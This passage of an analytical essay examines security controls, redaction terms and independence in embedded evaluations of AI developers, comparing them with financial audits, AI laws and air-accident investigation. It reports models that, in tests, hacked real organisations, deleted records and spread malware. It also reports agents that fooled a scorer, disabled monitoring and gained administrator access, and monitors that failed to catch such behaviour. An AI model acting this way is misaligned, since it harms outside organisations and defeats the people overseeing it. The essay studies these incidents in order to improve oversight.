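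Hurel and colleagues then propose technical, procedural and contractual controls. To guard against theft, the developer would keep the weights in a secure environment that allows no exports, and the two organisations would together limit access to what the evaluation needs, log and review sessions, and screen staff. Their contract would also require the evaluator to destroy its data. To prevent accidental exposure, they would add software that detects leaks, security training and a duty to report incidents. Hardware security keys and a check of the evaluator's security would reduce the risk from stolen credentials.

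The example also shows that the row is too broad, because it groups activations with weights. A developer can compute activations on its own servers and show them to an evaluator without giving them a chance to copy the weights. The risk of theft would then probably be well below high, and the evaluator could still answer the original question.

The developer is solely responsible for eight of the paper's 21 sets of controls and shares responsibility for the other 13 with the evaluator. The paper proposes no controls specifically against manipulation, although it rates that risk as high for anyone who can change a model's internals.

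The matrix only partly covers embedded evaluation, because it has no row for staff interviews, incident records or access to monitoring systems. The closest row is evaluation results, where accidental exposure is rated high. The paper also covers only harm that people cause or make possible, which excludes models that misbehave during a test. It was published in May 2026, and that omission became important two months later.

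### METR's confidentiality rules

METR works with several competing developers, so a leak from METR could hurt all of them. METR (2026) described its precautions in February in *How We Protect Confidential Information*. METR sorts information into six levels, from public to internally siloed. It gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating the model can see its outputs or know which company made it.

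METR checks applicants' backgrounds and references, and trains new staff with mock questioning. Its policy also covers less obvious leaks. A sensitive name in a calendar entry may appear on the screen outside a meeting room, and a forecast on a public prediction market may reveal inside knowledge. Even confirming that METR does not have access to something can help an outsider work out what it can access.

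METR's technical controls include phishing-resistant logins, a list of approved devices for most services, and central logging to detect unusual activity. METR tests and audits its security at least once a year. It also has a SOC 2 Type I certification, which covers the design of its controls at one point in time but not how well they work over a longer period.

### Two security incidents at METR

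The next month, an attacker stole one of METR's API keys, the codes that let software use a company's models. METR (2026) explained in *Update on Security at METR* that a researcher had been running agents on a personal cloud server, which a fault in an AI-written app left open to the internet. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR.

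The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive data. METR was slow to notice because heavy use was normal and it wasn't paying for the credits. METR revoked the researcher's access, replaced the credentials and told the developer. METR has since tightened its rules on using its credentials on outside machines and added spending alerts where it could.

In May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and possibly to get access to frontier models. The hackers relied heavily on AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, and tried to phish its staff. METR shut down nearly all its public services and cut off internal access to sensitive data while it worked out how far the attack had gone.

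Around the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query the database behind its public transcript viewer. The bug made unpublished evaluation data accessible, including some outputs of sensitive models that should not have been in that database. METR took the service down during the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found and reported it.

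The attackers had probed this service in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or reached any non-public data. METR believes nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident. Its security consultant, Calif, validated its findings on the March theft.

The May incident seems more worrying than the March theft, even though the attackers apparently got nothing. METR's separation of sensitive material worked in March, because the compromised researcher didn't have any, but it had already failed before the attackers arrived in May. METR learned of the bug from a stranger. It has since moved its public services onto separate infrastructure, hired a security lead and expanded its logging.

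### Tests that reached real organisations

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which they had to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden data. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities for several developers, had built the exercises.

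In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another exercise, Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

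On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed the fourth incident, which happened in January during another exercise that Irregular had built. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 could not abort its task and then broke into outside systems.

#### Who was responsible for isolation

Anthropic told the models in their instructions that they had no internet access, but they did have it, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular and a misconfiguration that neither company had noticed. Neither company says in its account of the July incidents who was supposed to check the connection before a test. Anthropic said that both companies could have reviewed the records more thoroughly, and that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

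Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the overlapping company name to human error. It also argues that realistic tests sometimes need controlled internet access, since real attackers use the internet. This is a fair point about test design, but it doesn't excuse these incidents, because Anthropic and Irregular both say the access was unintended. The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, had deliberately allowed internet access in the test where Mythos 5 attacked a software project.

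The same problem affected other developers. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet and exploited a real website, which OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August. Meta reported a similar breach. Irregular treats the disclosures as one underlying issue and has not said how many incidents there were. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over 'spin' in AI hacking postmortem* quotes the computer scientist Alan Woodward's objection that "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." I think Woodward is right. Knowing the shared cause helps Irregular fix the problem, but outsiders need the number of incidents to judge the harm.

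#### How Anthropic found the incidents

Anthropic began looking for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified the three incidents by the next. On 27 July it notified Irregular and the affected organisations. The two organisations it reached had not detected anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April.

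Until then, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. A sample can easily miss events this rare. The July incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched, so a random 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9⁶).

Irregular adds that ordinary security alarms are of little use here, because the models are supposed to be hacking, so the alarms constantly flag legitimate actions. It also usually has only 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation, which can't leave much time for reading transcripts.

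#### What changed

Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, then resumed them with new practices for any organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards:

- The test runs in an isolated environment, without internet access by default, and the evaluator verifies this before every evaluation.
- Under close supervision, the model first tries to escape, so that people can find the weaknesses before the real test.
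- The evaluator confirms that the task is solvable, because agents with impossible tasks often look for other ways to finish.
- The instructions state what the model may and may not do, and don't just describe the environment. "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
- A monitor watches the run as it happens, ends it if the model leaves the permitted scope and alerts a person.

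Anthropic tested its new blocking monitors on the incidents and found they caught this kind of behaviour reliably. A separate monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. OpenAI said it would review its rules for outside tests, including when to allow internet access and when a test must stop.

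### Whether security requires narrow access

A security team could reasonably conclude that outsiders should see as little as possible. Each additional person with access gives attackers another target, and hackers did target METR. Evaluators also still know a company's weaknesses after they leave, and may later work with its competitors.

Companies can restrict how evaluators handle sensitive material without restricting what they may ask about. OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues more than a thousand unredacted transcripts to analyse on its premises, and protected its secrets by limiting what they could publish. The testers who examined OpenAI's monitor had escorts and used devices that stayed in the building. Neither of METR's security incidents could have exposed material that existed only on a developer's own machines.

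Screening and logging won't stop an evaluator from remembering a weakness, and a log of what the evaluator read may reveal a leak only after it has happened. Travel and security checks are also harder for a small organisation than for METR, which can spread the cost over more projects.

Working on site also does little to stop a test from harming outsiders. OpenAI itself ran the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face, using its own infrastructure. Isolation and live monitoring address that danger wherever the evaluator works. Keeping evaluators away from incident records or staff would not have prevented any of these attacks.

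Restricting outside testers' access can make a company less secure. Outside testers found vulnerabilities in the monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Anthropic's staff came across the transcripts of the fourth incident only because they were gathering material for METR. For most of what an embedded evaluator needs to see, controlled access on site is therefore better justified than withholding access. This does not apply to giving evaluators a copy of the weights, because a leak could not be reversed and they can usually do the same work on the developer's servers.

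## How independent embedded evaluators are

The controls that protect a company's secrets during an evaluation also let the company influence what the evaluator learns and publishes. OpenAI, for example, kept the right to cut non-public material from METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face incident. Whether such a report counts as independent depends on the terms the company and evaluator agreed to, which varied a good deal even within 2026.

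An evaluator's independence depends on who chooses the questions, selects the data and pays for the work. It also depends on who decides whether to publish the findings, what to cut from them, and whether to invite the evaluator back. Readers could treat a report as entirely outside evidence if the evaluator controlled all of these decisions, but if the company controlled them all, the report would be closer to a consultant's advice that the client had chosen to release.

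Anthropic said in October that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. That is a sensible minimum, but a company could still choose the questions and edit the answers of an evaluator with no financial ties to it.

### Three sets of terms

METR published work under three different sets of terms between August and November 2026.

| | Hugging Face investigation (August) | Review of Anthropic's misalignment section (October) | Assessment of AI's effect on Anthropic's research (November) |
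|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Seven, agreed with OpenAI, which set the dates | Whether one section of Anthropic's risk report held up | How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research |
| Data | OpenAI supplied it, and the investigators could ask for more | Anthropic's internal report only | Extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews |
| Payment | None, but about $400,000 of free API credits | None, under METR's general policy | None, but free tokens |
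| Company's power over the text | Could redact any non-public information | Could veto publication or redact any part | Could redact any non-public information |
| What the company cut | Some raw reasoning, some figures and details of the main model's training | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Companies did not cut more when the terms were stricter. Anthropic could have blocked publication in October, but Jurkovic and colleagues reported only minor changes to wording and methodology, with no redactions and no changes to their conclusions. METR had better terms in November but lost most of its best evidence to cuts.

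The likely reason is that METR had seen much more confidential information than the October reviewers. The November team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people and spent eleven weeks on the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. As evaluators get more access, companies will probably want to remove more of what they write.

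A veto can hide more from readers than even a broad right to redact. Almost everything the investigators wrote about the agents at OpenAI was non-public at the time, so OpenAI could in principle have removed nearly the whole report. But OpenAI had agreed at the outset that METR and Redwood could describe the scope and terms of their work, so even then readers would have known that an investigation had taken place and that its findings were missing. If Anthropic had vetoed the October review, readers might never have learned that METR had written it.

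#### Who chose the questions

METR and Redwood reached their agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and started work on site that evening. They were to establish which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they collaborated. These six questions closely resemble ones in METR's proposal for incident investigations, published the day before the agreement, so METR got a good part of what it wanted. OpenAI added a seventh question, about whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was reasonable, though a "yes" would shift some of the blame from the model to the test.

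The agreement left out three topics from METR's proposal: whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and how good OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were. The answers to several of these questions could have embarrassed OpenAI.

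OpenAI said it chose 26 June as the start date because a model first gained administrator access to the company's internal software service that day. It chose 13 July as the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened then. These dates make sense for an inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, but less sense for one into what OpenAI's agents had been doing. By OpenAI's own account, the agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and continued to compromise the company's own systems after 13 July.

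### How a redaction summary statement works

METR puts a statement summarizing any redactions at the top of a report. In the Hugging Face report, for example, Wijk and colleagues stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the report explicitly noted it.

Suppose a company asks an evaluator to remove an engineer's name, the size of a computing cluster irrelevant to the findings, and the fact that a monitor was switched off for a week. The evaluator can delete the name and the cluster size without comment. The monitoring failure is important, so the evaluator tries to agree with the company on a vaguer description, perhaps that the company removed details about a gap in its monitoring. If they agree, that description goes into the report and the standard statement remains accurate. If the company refuses, the evaluator can use the statement to warn readers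 that something important is missing.

The Hugging Face report contains a real note of this kind, saying that OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model. In November, METR had so many important redactions that it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. METR added that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the information Anthropic wanted removed. Readers of such a description may know that information is missing but have little idea how much.

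The statement makes it hard for a company to cut the damaging part of a report and present the rest as complete. Its protection is limited in other ways:

- The evaluator decides what is important, and does so in relation to its own conclusions. The details of the model's training would be very important to someone asking why the model was so persistent, but the agreement excluded that question.
- The statement covers the report and not the evidence behind it. If a company never hands over a record, it has nothing to redact.
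- Edits that remove no information do not count as redactions. Wijk and colleagues made changes to structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. Some of these probably improved the report, but a report can also become gentler without losing a single fact.
- In a report on several companies, one statement may cover them all. METR did this in its Frontier Risk Report, so readers can't use the statement to compare how much each company removed.

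METR has also judged companies' redactions of their own reports. For its March review of Anthropic's sabotage report, METR (2026) read the unredacted text and assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. This gives the company a reason to redact only what it can justify, because an outsider has seen the redacted passages and can object publicly.

### The critics' argument

Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic announced METR's wider access, that "METR is not capable of being a meaningful check on Anthropic." Readers of the Hugging Face report similarly objected that OpenAI had broad editorial control, that the team was too small and its questions too narrow, and that METR's access to the next incident depended on OpenAI's goodwill. They thought hardly any other industry would call such an investigation independent.

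Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. The company controls the scope of the investigation and the text of the report.
2. The evaluator needs the company's permission to do similar work in future.
3. An evaluator in this position will shape its findings in the company's favour, whether or not it means to.

#### Control of scope and text

The record mostly supports the critics on scope. Between 13 and 19 July, OpenAI's agents compromised more of the company's own infrastructure, and by the end they had administrator access to part of it. This is arguably more relevant to loss of control than the attack on Hugging Face, because a developer needs to control its own systems to stop its agents. OpenAI disclosed the later compromise at the Black Hat security conference and in its own report. But Wijk and colleagues had no transcripts from that part of the incident, and checking OpenAI's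 account of it was outside their scope, so the public has only the company's version.

OpenAI was much more flexible about data, and twice invited the investigators back after they had pointed out limitations in their drafts. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not simply want a quick endorsement, and some critics of the investigation overlook it.

The investigation also shows that an evaluator's bargaining power comes from being free to report gaps in the data. The investigators could not demand any record, but OpenAI had to choose between supplying more data and publishing alongside a report in which they said their conclusions rested on a minority of the evidence. An evaluator loses this power if the company can delete the caveats, so the right to describe scope and terms is valuable even though it covers none of the findings.

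OpenAI refused to let the investigators from METR and Redwood run the main model. It said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not use it either. That restriction may have been too strict, but it is a weaker example of company control than a ban on outsiders alone would be.

#### The need for future access

METR accepts that it depends on the companies' cooperation. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work relies on "developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies".

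Money is a small part of this dependence. The investigators used $400,000 of credits, less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments METR had announced that month. METR could have paid for an investigation of this size out of donations, but it could get the transcripts only from OpenAI.

The companies also need evaluators. Anthropic and OpenAI have both publicly promised to embed outside teams, and a company that dropped METR right after a critical report would face awkward questions. So far, METR does not seem to have lost any access because of its criticism. Anthropic gave it much wider access after the May review found serious problems in the company's staff survey. Within a month of METR and Redwood reporting vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI preliminarily agreed to another assessment of it.

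This protection could weaken as the number of evaluators grows. Anthropic and OpenAI already work with several outside organisations each. More evaluators would improve coverage and bring in different views, but they would also make it easier for a company to give less work to the strictest one while truthfully saying that outsiders still examined its models.

#### Whether the findings favour the company

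Wijk and colleagues provide the best direct evidence for the critics' conclusion. They say they were "consciously aware" that their work might discourage developers from bringing in outside researchers after future incidents. This awareness affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

This admission is unusually frank, and the investigators had a respectable motive. If the first company to let outsiders investigate a live incident had received a report it considered unfair, other companies might well have refused to do the same, and the public would have learned less. But a wish to please OpenAI would have led to the same choices. Readers cannot tell which sentences were changed because of this concern, since the investigators did not list them.

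METR's published criticisms put some limit on how large the effect could be. One of the clearest is about Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that in the public version, Anthropic described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. It considered this more likely too high than too low, but thought an overall speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

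Anthropic's public wording was not false, but it gave readers more confidence than the company had in a number that its own warning threshold depended on. METR reported the difference even though Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. An evaluator concerned only with keeping its access would probably not have reported it.

However, published criticisms are a biased sample, because we see only the ones that the evaluator chose to include and the company allowed. The bias is greatest where a company can veto a review or withdraw from a study without public notice.

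METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports several times. It has often criticised the arguments, but each time it has agreed with the overall judgement that the risk was low or very low. An honest evaluator would agree if the risk really was low, but so would one that was reluctant to offend, so these reviews can't show how METR would behave if it concluded that a company's model was too dangerous to use. No embedded evaluator has yet published that finding, which would be the hardest to publish.

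One remedy is to let readers check the evaluator's work. Cotra, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, argues that evaluators should share as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgement on difficult scientific questions. She adds that companies would then find it much harder to get away with hiring "overly-friendly evaluators".

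The Hugging Face report does fairly well by this standard because it includes a long account of its methods and many excerpts, though not the prompts or code used for the analysis. A reader who thinks the investigators were too kind to OpenAI can check much of the same evidence and reach a harsher view. METR's November assessment does badly because of its redactions. On this view, heavy redaction threatens independence more than a softened tone does, because readers who have the facts can partly correct for tone.

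### The companies' reasons for limits

Anthropic described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in removing this information, but there is also a safety argument for doing so. A detailed explanation of how AI is speeding up one company's research would help others speed up theirs, and METR was studying that speed-up because it might be dangerous.

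OpenAI cited intellectual property as its reason for limiting excerpts of raw reasoning and for most of its other cuts. Some of the cuts look trivial from outside. For example, OpenAI removed part of the name one agent had given itself, and the investigators replaced the missing part with "[big]". The company also had practical reasons to keep the work narrow, because its own investigation was still under way and its staff were unusually busy.

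These reasons justify redactions better than they justify a narrow scope. An evaluator who sees a secret on site can leave it out of the report and still say whether it changes the conclusion. If the company rules out a question, nobody outside learns anything about the answer. A shortage of time might explain why a brief investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, but not why no outside team was asked to look at them later.

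The Hugging Face report mostly describes the exclusions as agreed, so it isn't clear which side proposed each one. Evaluators could clarify this with almost no loss of confidentiality by listing the questions they asked to investigate and the company's reason for refusing any of them.

### Who pays the evaluator

METR refuses company money, but Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

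Anthropic's share would come to about $200 million a year. Even if all of it went to Accenture, it would be only about 0.3% of the firm's annual revenue of around $70 billion, so Accenture as a whole would not depend on Anthropic. But Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work, might depend heavily on Anthropic.

In financial auditing, for example, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million in 2000, the year before Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. This was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was one of the most important clients of the Houston office that did the audit. More than half of the fee was for services other than the audit, which gave Andersen another reason to keep Enron happy. Accenture is in a somewhat similar position because it also helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and good relations with a leading developer help with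 that work.

Donations can also create pressure. A foundation may have strong views about AI risk, and an evaluator that depends on it might hesitate to report that a danger was smaller than expected. METR's funding therefore protects it better against a bias toward understating risk than against a bias toward overstating it. Having several kinds of funders helps, as long as they don't all favor the same conclusion.

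### Staff who know each other or change employers

METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges quotes this disclosure and argues that, under the rules for accountants, METR would probably have to recuse itself from evaluating Anthropic. He notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would generally have a conflict of interest.

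The comparison with accountants is fair. In 2016, Ernst & Young paid $9.3 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that two of its audit partners had become too close to clients. One of them was romantically involved with a client's chief accounting officer. Such ties are a problem even if nobody asks for a favour, because people are reluctant to criticise a friend's work harshly and tend to believe a friend's explanations.

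People also move between evaluators and developers. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding the project that became METR, and Fabien Roger moved from Redwood Research to Anthropic. Neither move suggests misconduct, and evaluators who have worked inside a developer often know better where to look. But a developer can usually pay much more than a nonprofit, and an evaluator who hopes to work there next year may be reluctant to embarrass it. Former employees may also hold shares in the company they left, which is why a ban on equity is important.

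US law addresses part of this problem for auditors by barring a firm from auditing a listed company if the company's chief executive or a senior finance executive worked for the firm on the company's audit during the previous year. Evaluators and developers could similarly agree that nobody who has assessed a company may take a job there for a year afterwards. But perhaps only a few hundred people can do this work well, and many of them have worked together before, so a strict rule might leave too few to staff an evaluation. Publishing each evaluator's past employers, shareholdings and close relationships would be an easier first step. The lead evaluator, at least, could be someone with no such ties to the company.

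### Evaluators who help fix what they assess

An embedded evaluator is most useful if it tells the company how to improve. But if METR returns to OpenAI to assess the monitoring again, it will partly be judging the results of its own advice.

Accountants call the risk of auditing one's own work a self-review threat. US law forbids auditors from keeping a client's books or designing its financial systems, but they may still report weaknesses they find. Similarly, an evaluator can point out a gap in monitoring coverage without compromising its independence, but it should not certify a replacement monitor that it designed.

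Sharing test material can make later tests less reliable. If Anthropic adjusts its monitor to catch all the covert attacks in the transcripts that METR's tester left behind, the monitor will do well when METR tries those attacks again, even if it is no better at catching others. METR could guard against this by keeping some attacks back or by sending a tester who had no part in the earlier exercise. Using a different organisation would be better still, because METR's testers may share ideas about how an attack would work.

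Something similar happens when an evaluator comments on a draft risk report. In March, METR dropped two significant objections after Anthropic revised its text. The argument was better as a result, but METR had helped to shape it before agreeing with it. Readers can allow for this if the review describes what was wrong at first, as METR's May review did.

### Ending the relationship

Being paid by a company does not by itself make an evaluator dependent, since companies also pay their financial auditors. But auditors have protections that embedded evaluators mostly lack. At a company listed in the United States, a committee of independent directors hires the auditor and sets its fee, so the executives whose accounts are being audited don't make those decisions alone. An auditor that cannot get the evidence it needs can also qualify its opinion or decline to give one, and investors will notice.

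The rules for replacing an auditor are probably the most useful for embedded evaluation. A listed company that dismisses its auditor has to announce it within four business days and disclose any recent disagreements over accounting or the scope of the audit. The auditor then states in a public letter whether it agrees with the company's account. These rules make it harder for a company to quietly switch auditors to get a more favorable opinion.

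An AI developer could accept a similar term in its contract with an evaluator such as METR. The developer could still choose not to invite the evaluator back, but it would have to announce publicly when an engagement ended or when it declined to renew one. The evaluator could publish its own explanation without the developer's approval.

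## Voluntary invitations, legal duties and audit standards

No law protected the evaluators embedded in AI companies in 2026 the way securities law protects a listed company's auditor. METR and Redwood Research got access to OpenAI because the company invited them, which it was not required to do. By December 2026, three American states and the European Union had laws on frontier AI, but these mostly require companies to give officials information and do much less to let outsiders go in and check it.

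### What the laws require

#### California

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. All frontier developers must report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

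The definition of an incident is narrow. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), it includes harm from a catastrophic risk and loss of control that causes death or bodily injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

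It isn't clear that the attack on Hugging Face would qualify. There were no reported injuries, and the known damage was far below the law's threshold for a catastrophe, which is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The remaining ground is deception, since the agents altered records to fool a scorer. The exemption for evaluations may not apply, because the benchmark was meant to elicit hacking rather than deception. But OpenAI could argue that a scorer is not part of its controls, or that the episode did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. The agents that disabled parts of OpenAI's monitoring fit the definition better, though the same question about catastrophic risk would come up.

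A report can also be very short. It must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. An official could learn from such a report that something had gone wrong, but not much about why.

SB 53 covers internal deployment. Large developers must send the Office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. Late amendments made these summaries confidential and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Each developer writes its own summary, so officials will learn about a risk only if the developer has assessed it.

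An earlier version of the bill would have required annual third-party audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, but the final law requires no audits. The earlier version delayed the requirement to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow.

#### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Much of its final text, including the provisions on internal use, comes from California's law. Like that law, it doesn't require audits.

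The shorter deadline will help only with incidents that a company has noticed. One of Anthropic's models broke into outside systems in January 2026, and the company found the transcripts in August. A 72-hour limit that runs from discovery would not have shortened that seven-month delay. A company that reports within three days will also know less about the cause than one that has had two weeks, so officials would need to ask for updates.

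Illinois went further with SB 315, the first state law to require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. The governor signed it in July 2026. Most of it takes effect at the start of 2027, and the audit requirement starts in 2028. If auditors check each company against its own published framework, as they would have under California's abandoned requirement, the audits will cover internal deployment only as far as that framework does, and a company that promised little could pass easily.

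#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Developers can show compliance by following its voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025 and Meta refused to sign. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for evaluators and found none. The Code is vague about how much access evaluators should get, which is why Charnock and colleagues proposed their three levels. It also sets deadlines for reporting incidents, which range from two to fifteen days depending on the harm and are five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

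The Act itself gives investigators much stronger powers. Under Articles 91 and 92, the Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A team like METR's could therefore enter a company on a government's authority instead of the company's. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

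However, the Act mainly covers models that a company places on the European market, and it exempts research and testing before release to that market. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were copies of a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The Commission might have trouble using its powers on that model, although it could ask about GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that was also involved. California's law applies to sufficiently large models whether or not the developer releases them.

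| | Disclosure | Independent audit | Access for investigators | Internal deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Public framework, incident reports within 15 days | No | No specific right | Yes, mainly through confidential summaries |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Public framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No | No specific right | Much as in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Broadly similar to the other states | Yes, every year from 2028 | Only what the audit requires | Depends on what the audit covers |
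| EU AI Act and Code | Documents and incident reports to the AI Office | External evaluation under the voluntary Code, with exceptions | The Commission can demand documents and access to models | Limited for models that stay inside the company |

None of these laws would have forced OpenAI to admit outside investigators in July 2026 and let them publish what they found.

### How much an audit can establish

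A duty to have an audit achieves little unless people agree on what an audit involves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor had to take on trust. Its definition of an audit covers a company's internal deployment, its security and how it makes decisions about safety, as well as its models.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible in January 2026? |
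|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly what the company provides about one system, over a limited time | Whether claims about that system hold up, if the information is accurate | Yes, the best existing practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, about the company as a whole | Whether the company manages its risks well, with less reliance on its statements | A near-term goal for leading developers |
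| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Much the same, with fewer assumptions | No |
| AAL-4 | Continuous evidence that would withstand attempts at deception | That the company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important | No |

The paper came out before the 2026 exercises, so placing them on this scale requires some judgement. The October review of Anthropic's misalignment section is at the bottom of AAL-1 or slightly below it, because the reviewers read one document and had little way to check its facts. The Frontier Risk Report had the company-wide scope of AAL-2, but METR largely relied on what three of the four companies said about their own safeguards, which is typical of AAL-1.

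In the two red-teaming exercises, by contrast, the testers saw live systems or internal code and interviewed staff, but looked at only one part of each company. The Hugging Face investigation also had far better evidence than most AAL-1 work provides, but its scope was narrow and left out the company's safeguards.

METR's employee-like access at Anthropic is the closest to AAL-2. It still differs from the paper's recommendations, which include standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Nothing in 2026 reached AAL-3. The levels are therefore useful mostly as a warning that a company can "pass an audit" without the auditor having ruled out deception, which nobody yet knows how to do at a frontier developer.

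To partly remedy heavy redaction, Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors publish a shortened report and give the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator. If Anthropic had agreed to this for METR's November assessment, a regulator could have read the evidence withheld from the public. Brundage and colleagues also want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Otherwise, an annual audit of the kind Illinois requires could remain a company's official result for months after the company had started using a much stronger model.

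The paper's many authors include METR's president, Chris Painter, and staff from Apollo Research. Both organisations would probably get more work if audits became compulsory, which is a reason to look carefully at the recommendation, though the levels mostly show how limited current evaluators' work is.

### The comparison with air accidents

People who want compulsory investigations often compare AI incidents with plane crashes. Common Dreams quotes two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and work with organisations like METR.

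The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) does much of this for aviation. Airlines must notify it immediately of accidents and of some dangerous events in which nobody was hurt, such as a fire in flight. They must also preserve the wreckage and recordings until investigators take them. NTSB staff can enter the site, inspect records and subpoena witnesses. The Board then publishes a report giving the probable cause and its recommendations.

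The National Transportation Safety Board's job is to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame. It can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft, and people suing for damages can't use its final report as evidence, though they can use its staff's factual findings. The Board is also separate from the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates airlines, so it can report the regulator's mistakes.

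#### Where the comparison holds

Like METR, the NTSB depends on companies for expertise, so it invites the aircraft's manufacturer and the airline to take part in the fact-finding. They can propose conclusions, but the Board writes the analysis. It also keeps lawyers and insurers out of the technical work. OpenAI's researchers could have had a similar role in the Hugging Face investigation. They would still have explained the data, but OpenAI would not have decided which dates and questions the investigators could cover.

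Secrecy need not be a major obstacle to outside investigations. The NTSB can see aircraft makers' trade secrets, but the law restricts what it may publish. It generally has to consult a company before releasing such information to protect public safety. In the voluntary investigations of 2026, developers often made the final decision on redactions. Under the NTSB's model, a developer could object, but a public body would decide.

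#### Where it fails

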